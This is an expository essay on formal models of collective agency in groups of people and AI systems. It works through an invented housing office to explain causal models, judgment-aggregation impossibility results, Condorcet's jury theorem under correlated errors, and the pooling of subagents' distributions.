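# Mathematical models of collective agency in networks of humans and AI systems

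## What a model of collective agency must specify

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to act as one agent. An agent is a system that selects actions according to their expected effects and would act differently if those effects were different. A collective agent is a set of interacting members that, as a whole, meets a stated test of agency. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether companies, courts and states qualify. Mathematical work on the question comes from fields including voting theory, game theory, information theory and the study of causation. Some of it now covers groups in which people and AI systems make decisions together. Most of the models that include AI date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers have barely tested them on deployed systems.

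### An invented housing office

In an invented example, three officers, Adler, Banerjee and Cole, decide applications for emergency housing. A recommender system, software that ranks items by a predicted score, orders the open cases. A language model reads each file and drafts an assessment that recommends granting or refusing the application. Each officer reads the draft and votes without consulting the other two, and the majority decides the case. An outside company supplies the language model to this office and many others. Every month the recommender retrains on records of how fast the officers closed earlier cases.

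Ms Duran met every legal condition for a home, but the office refused her. Adler and Banerjee voted against her, following the draft, which misstated her income. Cole voted for her. The recommender puts cases that look slow last, so hers came up late in the day, when nobody had time to open the full file. No officer wanted to turn away an eligible applicant. The language model has no vote, and the recommender only predicts how long a case will take. The refusal letter carries the name of the office. A model of collective agency must specify who refused her.

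A formal model has to specify four things, the first of which is its list of members. A member is any person, organisation, language model or recommender system that is a node in the network. The office has at least five members, three officers and two pieces of software. The supplier could be a sixth and the council that wrote the voting rule a seventh. The choice matters because a model that leaves out the supplier treats errors in the drafts as chance rather than as the result of somebody's decisions.

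The model must also specify the interaction graph, which has an arrow from one member to another when the first one's output affects the second. Arrows run from the language model and the recommender to each officer, but not between officers. Because the recommender retrains on the officers' work, arrows also run from the officers back to the recommender, forming a loop.

The modeller must also state the rule or process that yields the joint outcome. In the office, this is an aggregation rule, a function that turns the members' judgments into the group's judgment. The office refuses if at least two officers vote to refuse. Markets and social media feeds have no vote, so the model describes how each member's behaviour depends on what the others did a moment earlier.

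Finally, a model must specify the test by which the whole counts as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a behavioural test, under which a group has collective agency when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Other tests exist and can give different results, but without some test the sentence "the office refused her" has no content that anyone could check.

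Modellers differ on what to specify. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes joint human-AI systems by their agents, each agent's autonomy, the pattern of interaction, the actions open to the collective and an accountability framework. This list includes the members and the graph, but it has the accountability framework roughly in place of a test of agency. That suits a paper about governance, but it does not establish whether the collective is an agent.

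### The mathematics the models share

Four concepts recur in nearly all of this work, and we can illustrate them with the office example and some made-up numbers. Suppose the language model's draft wrongly recommends refusal for one in five eligible applicants whose cases come up late in the queue. For these applicants, each officer votes to refuse with probability 0.1 when the draft is right and 0.8 when it is wrong.

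A probability distribution over outcomes lists every possible outcome with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If the draft is right, the chance that at least two of the three officers refuse is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If the draft is wrong, it is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. Drafts are right with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2, so the overall chance of refusal is 0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2 × 0.896, or about 0.202. The distribution is therefore 0.202 for refusal and 0.798 for a grant.

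Each officer alone wrongly refuses 24% of these applicants. If three officers with that error rate made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong only 14.5% of the time. The actual majority is wrong more often because the shared draft leads the officers to err on the same cases, and a majority vote reliably cancels errors only when they fall on different cases.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits as −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the office's decision has 0.725 bits. An observer who knows whether the draft was right has 0.244 bits of uncertainty left on average, so the mutual information between draft and decision is 0.481 bits, about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the decision.

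The measure has no direction, though, and it can be positive between members who never interact. Adler's and Banerjee's votes share 0.12 bits because both officers read the same draft, although neither sees the other's vote.

Questions about what causes what need a structural causal model. In the definition that Jørgensen and colleagues use, it consists of a set of variables, a graph of arrows without loops, an independent source of chance for each variable, and a function that computes each variable from that chance and from the variables with arrows into it. For the office, let each U be a random number between 0 and 1, and let L be 1 for a late case and 0 for an early one:

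- D = 1 (the draft is wrong) if U_D < 0.2, otherwise 0
- V = 1 (an officer votes to refuse) if that officer's U < 0.1 + D × (0.2 + 0.5 × L), otherwise 0
- Y = 1 (the office refuses) if at least two of the three votes equal 1, otherwise 0

The middle line includes the effect of the queue. Early in the day an officer has time to open the file, and a wrong draft then leads to a refusal vote with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. The monthly retraining creates a loop in the graph, but a modeller can remove it by giving each month its own copy of the variables, with arrows from this month's votes to next month's queue.

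An intervention replaces the function for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other functions unchanged. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. Among late cases in which Adler votes to grant, the office refuses 4.3%. If somebody forces Adler to vote to grant in every late case, the office refuses 13.6% of them. The rates differ because Adler's vote to grant is evidence that the draft was right only when Adler votes freely.

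| Intervention on late cases | Eligible applicants refused |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Force Adler's vote to "grant" | 13.6% |
| Move the case to the front of the queue | 6.6% |
| Correct every draft | 2.8% |

### Agency, control and accountability

Someone who asks who refused Ms Duran may want to know whether the office is an agent, who controls its decisions, or who is accountable for them. Public argument tends to treat these as one question, but using a model to answer one leaves the others unanswered.

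A group is an agent only if its joint behaviour varies with the expected effects of that behaviour. Courts might, for example, begin to overturn the office's wrongful refusals, at a cost to the office. If the officers then meet, rewrite the instructions for the language model and reserve time for late cases, and wrongful refusals fall, this is initial evidence that the office is an agent. If nobody reads the rulings, each officer sees only the next draft, and nothing changes, the office does not meet the definition, even though every officer is an agent.

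Control depends on what an intervention would change, and the table gives a rough ranking. Correcting the drafts or moving the case up the queue has far more effect than changing one officer's vote, so the most control lies at a point in the process where no one votes or signs. The ranking would be the same in both versions of the office until the courts step in, so it can't be used to decide whether the office is an agent.

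Accountability depends on law and morality as well as on causes. Suppose housing law makes the council responsible for every refusal. The council then owes Ms Duran a remedy in both versions, whether or not the office is an agent, and even though no councillor handled her file. The language model had the largest effect on the result but cannot pay compensation. The graph and the equations do not determine whether its supplier should pay.

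Several writers separate these questions in their own terms. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List holds that an entity can act on beliefs and goals without being a moral agent, since moral agency is the more demanding standard. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats moral and legal agency as different categories even for single human beings, and treats individual versus collective agency as a separate dimension. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes a collective of AI agents called the Board, in which one agent was a major coordinator but not the author of the whole project. The paper warns that observers look for a leader to blame and may settle on a visible one who was not the main source of what the collective did. This is an interpretation of a single episode, and the paper does not claim that the Board met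 every criterion of corporate agency. The same warning applies to the office, where Adler's name is on the file.

### What it takes to act together

Philosophers disagree about which facts about a group's members make "we did it" literally true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example by John Searle in which people scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another occasion, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributed the difference to what the participants intend. A model that uses only recorded behaviour couldn't distinguish the two cases, since the recordings would match. Interventions might help. If somebody held one dancer back, the others would probably adjust, while the people running from the rain would keep going.

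Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds joint action out of individual intentions that interlock. Applied to the three officers, his account has five parts:

- Each officer intends that they decide the case together.
- Each intends that this happen partly through the intentions of the others.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another along the way.
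- Each officer's intention lasts, other things equal, only as long as the others' intentions do.
- All of this is largely out in the open among them.

Ordinary rationality then does the rest. An officer who intends the joint decision and hides a document that Cole needs is being inconsistent.

The encyclopedia credits David Velleman with the objection that a person can only intend what is up to that person to settle, and what we do is never up to me alone. Bratman answers with the fourth condition. If I know that your intention will last as long as mine, I can be confident that by keeping mine I help to bring about our action. He presents the five conditions as sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary, so other mechanisms could also produce a shared intention, which leaves room for software. He also sets aside the complications that arise in larger groups, which leaves a gap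 when the account is applied to a network of thousands.

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Margaret Gilbert, 2022) bases collective action on joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means acting so as to emulate a single holder of that goal. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, in conditions of common knowledge. In Gilbert's example, Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José stops, Marta has the standing to rebuke him, and he cannot drop out without fault unless she agrees. Reaching the bank remains their collective goal even if both privately hope never to arrive. Gilbert also allows people to commit themselves in advance to whatever a given process decides. This fits the office example well, because Cole lost the vote and is still bound by the refusal.

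Much of the dispute is about obligation. Gilbert thinks an adequate account must include what the parties owe one another. Bratman calls such obligations "separable" from the structure of shared intention and gives the example of a string quartet whose members all deny owing each other anything but still play well together. Critics of Gilbert find her claim that no party may leave unilaterally too strong. Some also suspect that her account is circular, because openly expressing readiness to one another already seems to be something people do together. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, questions whether Bratman's theory is the more economical of the two.

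On Bratman's account, the shared goal appears in each member's own intentions, so a model can derive it from those intentions, whereas on Gilbert's it may match no member's personal goal and needs a separate variable. Jørgensen and colleagues complain that the philosophical accounts generally lack the formal machinery to identify collective agents. *On Acting Together* (1990) is an early partial exception. It defines a team's joint commitment in a logic of belief, action and time, and derives from it the kinds of communication that team members will often need.

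List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that some groups are agents over and above their members, which neither Bratman's nor Gilbert's account requires. For List, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He argues on explanatory grounds that some groups qualify. If economists cannot make sense of what a firm does without ascribing goals to it, they have a provisional reason to think that it has goals. Acting jointly is not enough to make a group an agent. When workers strike together, on List's view, the agents are still the individual workers. Disagreement inside a group does not count against its agency, so Cole's dissent is no evidence that the office lacks a view.

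Some critics reply that groups have intentions only in an "as if" sense, by analogy or because a legal system declares it so. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) accepts List and Pettit's aim but objects that they never connect the functional side of agency with the normative side, meaning the principles to which a group holds itself. The most important objection for a network that includes software concerns outside control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group's apparent rationality is no reason to credit it with a mind if the attitudes of its members, or of somebody else, already explain everything it does. An office whose officers just signed whatever the supplier's model produced would not qualify as an agent on this ground. Pettit responds that some voting procedures lead a group to conclusions that none of its members holds. The theorem he proved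 with List on combining judgments explains why groups come under pressure to adopt such procedures.

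## How groups and institutions form one judgment from many

Suppose the law requires the housing office to house an applicant if and only if he is eligible and his need is urgent. For now, suppose also that the three officers read Mr Osei's file themselves, without the language model. Adler thinks he is eligible and his need is urgent. Banerjee thinks he is eligible but his need is not urgent. Cole thinks his need is urgent but he is not eligible.

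| | Eligible? | Urgent? | House him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | yes | yes | yes |
| Banerjee | yes | no | no |
| Cole | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each officer applies the law correctly to their own findings. But if the office decides every question by majority vote, it records that Mr Osei meets both conditions and then refuses him.

Scholars of law and economics first described this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, argued that it can arise in any group that judges logically connected questions, and they called it the discursive dilemma. It arises because a different majority accepts each premise. Adler and Banerjee accept one, Adler and Cole accept the other, and only Adler accepts both.

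### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, so perhaps another would do better. List and Pettit showed that a large class of rules fails in the same way. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge a list of propositions. The list contains at least P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". Judgments are all-or-nothing, which sets the problem apart from the pooling of probabilities. A person's judgment set consists of the propositions that he or she accepts, and a rational set has three properties:

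- **Completeness:** for every proposition on the list, the set contains either it or its negation.
- **Consistency:** the set never contains both a proposition and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** the set contains every proposition on the list that follows logically from others in the set.

The theorem also places three conditions on the aggregation rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of rational judgment sets.
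- **Anonymity:** if the members swap judgment sets among themselves, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

No aggregation rule that meets these three conditions always gives the group a rational judgment set.

Mr Osei's case is enough to prove this for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with the same number of supporters get the same verdict. Two officers accept each of "eligible", "urgent" and "not both", so the office must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "eligible and urgent", the negation of "not both". But "eligible and urgent" implies "eligible", which the office has rejected.

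The argument extends to any larger odd number. Adding one officer who accepts both premises and one who rejects both leaves the three propositions with equal support. For even numbers, the argument uses a tie. If half the group accepts "eligible and urgent" and half accepts its negation, the rule must treat the two alike. The proof doesn't depend on the threshold, so a two-thirds rule fails too.

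The result resembles Arrow's theorem on combining rankings of options. Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. Under this condition, the office cannot treat "house him" as a conclusion from the other two questions, even though the answer legally depends on them.

### The ways out and their costs

To avoid the contradiction, a group has to give up one of the six requirements. What happens to Mr Osei depends on which one it gives up.

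| Procedure | Eligible? | Urgent? | House him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises, derive the rest | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on the conclusion only | open | open | no |
| Vote in the order house, eligible, urgent | yes | no | no |
| Vote in the order house, urgent, eligible | no | yes | no |
| Let Banerjee decide | yes | no | no |
| Require more than two thirds | open | open | open |

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The officers vote on eligibility and urgency, and the law determines the decision from those votes, so the office can give reasons for its decision. But it houses a man whom two of its three officers would refuse. The group also has to agree on which propositions are premises. Housing law makes them easy to identify here, but List and Pettit point out that logic alone does not determine which propositions are premises, and that one person may treat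 as a premise what another treats as a conclusion.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the officers vote only on whether to house Mr Osei. The outcome matches the majority's wish, but the office has no collective reason for it. A refusal letter has to name the condition he failed, but for each condition, a majority thinks he met it.

In a sequential procedure, the group decides the questions one at a time, and earlier verdicts bind later ones. This keeps the verdicts consistent, but the result depends on the order of the questions. If the officers vote on housing first and eligibility second, they must then find that the need is not urgent, although two of them think it is. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome or the official reason for it.

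The simplest solution is to give up anonymity. If Banerjee decides everything, the office's judgments are as consistent as Banerjee's. A milder version lets a chair decide only when the votes conflict. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, reports that List and Pettit later rejected giving up anonymity on democratic grounds and because the group loses the information spread across its members. Moen also discusses a distance-based rule, which picks the rational judgment set that disagrees least with the members' verdicts. This rule doesn't settle Mr Osei's case, because accepting everything, accepting only "eligible" and accepting only "urgent" each produce four disagreements with the officers' verdicts. The office would also need a tie-breaking rule.

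Groups can also give up completeness, which means leaving some questions undecided. If a proposition and its negation count as one, then requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k on each of k propositions guarantees consistency. With three questions and three officers, this rule requires unanimity, which leaves Mr Osei waiting indefinitely.

The remaining option is to narrow the universal domain by bringing the members' views closer together. They need not agree, as long as they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. In an odd-numbered group, the person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group's views match that person's and are consistent. The three officers cannot form such a line. Only Adler wants to house Mr Osei, so Adler must stand at one end. Whoever stands in the middle then disagrees with both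 of the others on one of the premises.

### From consistent judgments to a group agent

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, bases his case for group agency on the pressure to be consistent. A group that pursues a purpose has to make judgments about how to act, and eventually its past judgments will imply an answer to a new question, but the members may vote the other way. Pettit imagines a political party that resolves in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September a majority may still want to spend more elsewhere, even if each member's views are consistent. A party that adopted all three positions could not act on them together, and voters would stop taking it seriously. It has to overrule the majority in September or revise an earlier position, and either way its position on some question will differ from what most members think.

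A group can reach a judgment that no member shares. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise gets two votes out of three, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. Under the premise-based procedure, the company makes the sacrifice anyway, and Pettit notes that no worker intends this at the moment of decision.

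He concludes that such a group is an intentional subject distinct from its members. But the members' judgments and the procedure they accept still determine all of the group's judgments. The theorem rules out only a simpler dependence, in which the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, through the same function for every question.

The theorem doesn't establish that a group with consistent judgments is an agent. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based rule and keep the housing office's record consistent, but agency depends on expected effects, and none of the theorem's conditions involves them. Pettit fills this gap by assuming that the group has a purpose and acts on its judgments. Whether that is true of the housing office is an open question.

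### Do the members control the procedure?

Moen objects that the procedure may only be a way for members to get what they want. Suppose the office votes on premises, and Banerjee cares only about the outcome. Banerjee thinks that Mr Osei is eligible but should not get a home yet. If everybody votes honestly, the office will house him, so Banerjee votes "not eligible". Cole honestly votes the same way, and the office refuses. Cole has a similar reason to deny that Mr Osei's need is urgent. If both misreport, the office records that Mr Osei is neither eligible nor in urgent need, although a majority believes the opposite on each point.

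The same thing happens in reverse under the conclusion-based procedure. If Banerjee and Cole care mainly that the office adopts their views on the premises, they will vote to house Mr Osei against their own opinion, because a refusal could force the office to drop one of those views. Moen finds the same result for a tenure committee under the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based rules. Under each rule, members get whichever they care about, the outcome or the reasons. Their preferences then explain the result, and the supposed group mind adds nothing to the explanation.

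This is a serious objection, but it depends on what the members know and want. Moen assumes that voters know how the others will vote, but the three officers do not consult one another. An officer who guesses wrong may put a false finding on record without getting the outcome they wanted. If the officers report what they believe, the objection does not affect Pettit's argument. List and Pettit knew about strategic voting and suggested ways to make honesty attractive, but Moen does not expect them to work. Even when members vote strategically, the procedure is still part of the explanation, because Banerjee has a reason to lie about eligibility only if the office votes on premises.

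An office could test which account fits it by having the officers write down their private findings, running comparable cases under both procedures, and looking at cases with the same pattern of findings as Mr Osei's. If the outcomes differ between procedures, the choice of procedure affects the office's decisions. If they stay the same because the officers adjust their votes, Moen is right about that office.

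### Group agents as a kind of AI

Software could take over the last step of the premise-based procedure by working out from the officers' findings whether the law requires a home. Pettit's argument would still apply. List goes further and treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and rules in place of electronic hardware. Both kinds of system combine inputs from several sources and update their beliefs in response to their environment. To function well, both must also be rational as wholes, whether or not their parts are rational.

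List uses two tests to support the comparison. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by how well it imitates an intelligent agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed calling something an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List expects systems that pass one test to do well on a suitable version of the other. But he regards passing only as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent.

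The parallel has limits, some of which List acknowledges. The people in a group make up the group, so its attitudes cannot change unless something about them or their organisation changes. The designers and operators of an AI system only influence it causally, and it may run for long periods without them. The impossibility theorem therefore matters only for groups, where it helps to answer the suspicion that a group's judgments are just its members' judgments. There is no comparable reason to think that an AI system's judgments are just those of its engineers.

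List also draws conclusions about corporate responsibility and the licensing of autonomous systems. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment, disputes them. List mostly compares groups with AI systems as separate things, but in the housing office the AI system works inside the group, which changes how well the group judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and a shared language model

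If all three officers adopt the language model's findings on eligibility and urgency, the discursive dilemma disappears. Their judgment sets are then identical, so if each set is consistent, the majority judgments are too. This consistency does not guarantee that the office decides more cases correctly.

The classic result on majority voting comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority in a group of three or more is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. With three voters, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so if each voter is right 70% of the time, the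 majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five voters and 92.2% with eleven.

The same arithmetic helps to choose between the procedures for Mr Osei. If each officer judges each premise correctly 70% of the time and errors are independent, an applicant who is both eligible and in urgent need has a 61.5% chance of getting a home under the premise-based procedure and a 48.5% chance under the conclusion-based one. An applicant who meets only one condition should not get a home, but has a 16.9% chance of getting one under the premise-based procedure and an 11.4% chance under the conclusion-based one. Voting on premises therefore suits an office that worries more about turning away people who qualify than about housing people who do not, and voting on the conclusion suits an office with the opposite priority.

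If all three officers always copy a language model that is right 75% of the time, each officer's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the office's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 75%, because three copies of one opinion contain no more information than the original. Real officers would probably copy only some of the time. In the following table, each officer decides independently in each case whether to copy the model, and otherwise uses their own judgment, whose errors are independent of the model's.

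| Share of cases in which an officer copies | Each officer is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Copying the model a little helps the office, because the model is more accurate than any one officer. Once officers copy it in more than about a third of cases, the office does worse than it did without the model. At that point the correlation between two officers' errors is only about 0.1, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the officers always err together. An office that judges the model by each officer's accuracy would see steady improvement and miss the decline in the office's overall performance.

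The loss comes from how the office uses the model. If one officer always follows the model and the other two never see its draft, the majority is right 80.5% of the time, which is higher than in any row of the table. Even if all three officers always copy the model, they do better than three independent officers when the model is right more than 78.4% of the time. To do better than eleven independent officers, the model would have to be right more than 92.2% of the time.

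These figures are invented, and a real office would have to estimate the correlation from data. Auditors could take cases whose correct answer later became clear, count how often two officers were both wrong, and compare that with the rate expected if their errors were independent. To isolate the draft's effect, they would need verdicts given with and without it, because a misleading file or shared training may also lead officers to err together.

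*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence from human groups that combining independent judgments improves accuracy. But once people can observe one another, social influence narrows the range of opinions, raises the group's error and makes people overconfident. The review also covers work in which groups with varied ways of thinking outperform groups of individually stronger but more similar members, a contrast like the one between the officers at 70% and the copies at 75%. Too much variety, however, causes friction.

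Most of this evidence comes from groups made up only of people or only of AI systems, and the review warns against assuming that findings carry over from one kind of task to another. Its most useful result for the housing office is that networks that gradually become denser can outperform any fixed structure, because members explore on their own before they pool what they found. By analogy, officers might record a verdict before they open the draft, though this may not work as well with a language model as it does among people.

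The problem grows when many offices buy the same model, which is called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose each of three offices wrongly refuses one in five eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, an eligible person who applies to all three has a 0.8% chance of being refused by all of them. If all three follow the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. Each office's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing one office at a time would not detect the difference. If the model misread Ms Duran's payslip in one town, it may well misread it in the next, but real offices would probably fall somewhere between 0.8% and 20%, since they collect different documents and give the model different instructions. Hemmatian and colleagues mention a similar problem in markets, where trading algorithms that behave alike can make prices more volatile.

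## How agents with different goals combine into a larger agent

The officers who judged Mr Osei's case disagreed about facts, but members of a group can also want different things. Suppose a council's health and education departments must decide together whether an empty building becomes flats, a clinic or a nursery. Both mainly want flats, but health's second choice is a clinic and education's is a nursery. A model of the council as one agent has to specify what the council wants, given what the departments want, and whether each department does better inside the council than alone.

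*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) uses the same kind of mathematical object for a larger agent and its members. The paper was first posted in 2025 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning a year later. It is about the parts of a neural network. The council is an invented example that is easier to follow than a network's internals, but the model fits it less well.

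### Members as probability distributions

An agent in this model is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose the health department assigns probability 0.90 to flats, 0.07 to a clinic and 0.03 to a nursery, while the education department assigns 0.90 to flats, 0.03 to a clinic and 0.07 to a nursery. These probabilities represent both what a department expects and what it wants, an idea taken from active inference, a theory of the brain. A department's welfare from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. For the health department, welfare is −0.11 nats from flats, −2.66 from a clinic and −3.51 from a nursery, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

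Language models are trained to raise the log-probability of their training text, so Lee and colleagues treat log-probability as the utility of the network and of each of its parts. For the parts this is an assumption, because training scores only the network's final output.

Statisticians have two standard rules for merging several distributions into one. Both use weights w₁ to wₙ that are non-negative and add up to 1:

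- Linear pool: P(o) = w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o) + … + wₙPₙ(o)
- Logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all outcomes, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The linear pool is an ordinary weighted average, which the council could carry out by picking a department at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and letting that department decide. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. Any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero, because that makes the whole product zero.

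*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) reviews the arguments for the linear and logarithmic pools. Any sensible rule should return the members' shared view when they all agree. Among rules that do this, only the linear pool gives the same answer whether the group merges outcomes before or after pooling, and only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the members learn new evidence before or after pooling. No rule has all three properties unless one member dictates the result.

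Pooling can also create beliefs that no member holds. Suppose two members both think that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 0.5 and the other gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The equal-weight linear pool gives the two events together a probability of 0.365, but independence would require 0.3575, so the group believes the events are slightly correlated even though neither member does. The logarithmic pool preserves independence when there are only two events, but Pennock and Wellman show that it can fail to do so when a third event depends on both.

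Lee and colleagues define a composite agent as the logarithmic pool of its members. A group gets the same pool if it averages its members' welfare functions and converts the average back into a distribution. Most neural networks perform the same operation in their last layer, where they add up contributions and turn the totals into probabilities.

### Who gains by joining

A member's welfare gap is its expected welfare under the pool minus its expected welfare under its own distribution:

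Δᵢ = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

The member gains if this gap is positive. The gap also equals H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ), where H is uncertainty in nats and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/Pᵢ) under P. The divergence measures how far the pool departs from the member. So a member gains only if its uncertainty exceeds the pool's by more than this divergence.

With two outcomes, the members cannot all gain. Suppose the nursery is no longer an option, and let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to flats and x the pool's. The gap becomes (x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)), so a member that leans towards flats gains only if the pool leans further that way. But the pool's probability always lies between the members' probabilities, so both lose if they lean in opposite directions, and the one that leans more strongly loses if they lean the same way. If the members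 give flats probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the pool gives 0.71, the first member gains 0.045 nats and the second loses 0.125. Lee and colleagues prove the result for two members, but the argument works for any number, because the member whose probability is furthest from one half always loses.

Under the linear pool, at least one member loses, regardless of the number of outcomes. When the members' distributions differ, their average is more uncertain than the individual distributions are on average. The weighted average of the members' gaps is therefore negative even before the divergences are subtracted, so at least one member's gap is negative.

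The logarithmic pool can benefit every member when there are at least three outcomes. In the construction that Lee and colleagues use, each member is nearly certain of a shared default, gives a small probability ε to a private outcome, and gives a far smaller probability to everyone else's private outcomes. Multiplying the distributions moves almost all of the private outcomes' probability to the default. Each member benefits because it gives up a small chance of an outcome it rated poorly and gets a greater chance of its favourite. This works for any set of weights, as long as no member has all the weight and ε is small enough.

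The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. The table compares the two departments with a pair that agrees less, using equal weights. In each pair, both members have the same gap.

| Members | Logarithmic pool | Gap, logarithmic | Gap, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) | (0.908, 0.046, 0.046) | +0.006 | −0.017 |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | (0.634, 0.183, 0.183) | −0.068 | −0.110 |

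In the 0.90 pair, pooling cuts the probability of a clinic by 2.4 percentage points. Of these, 0.8 move to flats, a gain of 0.019 nats for health, and 1.6 move to a nursery, a loss of 0.014 nats. In the 0.60 pair, pooling cuts the probability of a clinic by 11.7 points. Of these, 3.4 move to flats, a gain of 0.024 nats for health, and 8.3 move to a nursery, a loss of 0.091 nats.

These cases suggest that unanimous benefit requires strong agreement about the best outcome. If the 0.60 pair keeps dividing its remaining probability three to one, both members gain only when each gives flats a probability above about 0.83. The threshold is about the same for the seven-to-three division in the 0.90 pair. It falls towards one half as the probability each member gives to the other's second choice approaches zero. For example, members at (0.70, 0.2999, 0.0001) and (0.70, 0.0001, 0.2999) each gain 0.18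 nats.

The 0.60 pair may still have a reason to cooperate. If the council committed itself to flats, each department would gain 0.39 nats by its own standard. The theorems are about who gains from a particular rule for combining goals, and a bargain could do better than that rule.

Some goals are incompatible under any weights. For example, three departments might each give 0.90 to a different outcome and 0.05 to each of the other two. A department gains only if the council gives its favourite more than 0.90. No distribution can do that for more than one department, so the choice of pool makes no difference here. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of members.

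The result also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the council's records list only "flats" and "other use", both departments in the 0.90 pair have the distribution (0.90, 0.10). Because they agree completely, the pool equals each of them and the gain of 0.006 disappears. This happens because the pooling rule can give different answers before and after outcomes are merged. A language model's vocabulary provides a fixed list of possible next words, but a council has no fixed list of outcomes, so an analyst could create or remove unanimous benefit by redrawing the categories.

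### Splitting an agent into subagents

An agent can also be split into subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution P without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any chosen number of different subagents, and that some of these can be fixed in advance. With two equally weighted subagents, for example, one can be almost any distribution Q if the other is proportional to P²/Q, because their pool is then P.

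This flexibility makes it hard to infer a group's members from its behaviour alone. The council at (0.908, 0.046, 0.046) could consist of the two departments, or of one member that is indifferent between all three uses and another at (0.995, 0.003, 0.003). In the first case everyone gains, while in the second the indifferent member gains nothing and the other loses.

Suppose now that the health department itself consists of two teams. If their weights add up to the department's weight, and their pool equals the department's distribution, the council's distribution stays exactly as it was. The benefits need not carry over to the teams:

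| | Distribution | Weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | (0.900, 0.070, 0.030) | 1/2 | +0.006 |
| Team that nearly rules out a nursery | (0.925, 0.072, 0.003) | 1/4 | −0.180 |
| Team that is open to a nursery | (0.709, 0.055, 0.236) | 1/4 | +0.231 |

The same group behavior can benefit every member at one level and harm some members at the level below. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone benefits, a member can be divided so that not all of the resulting members benefit. A claim that everyone benefits is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level at which members are counted.

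If a member is split into identical copies, each copy has the same gap as the original. A member that gains still gains after a small enough change to its distribution. If a composite agent can be divided into members that all gain, so can every composite agent close enough to it.

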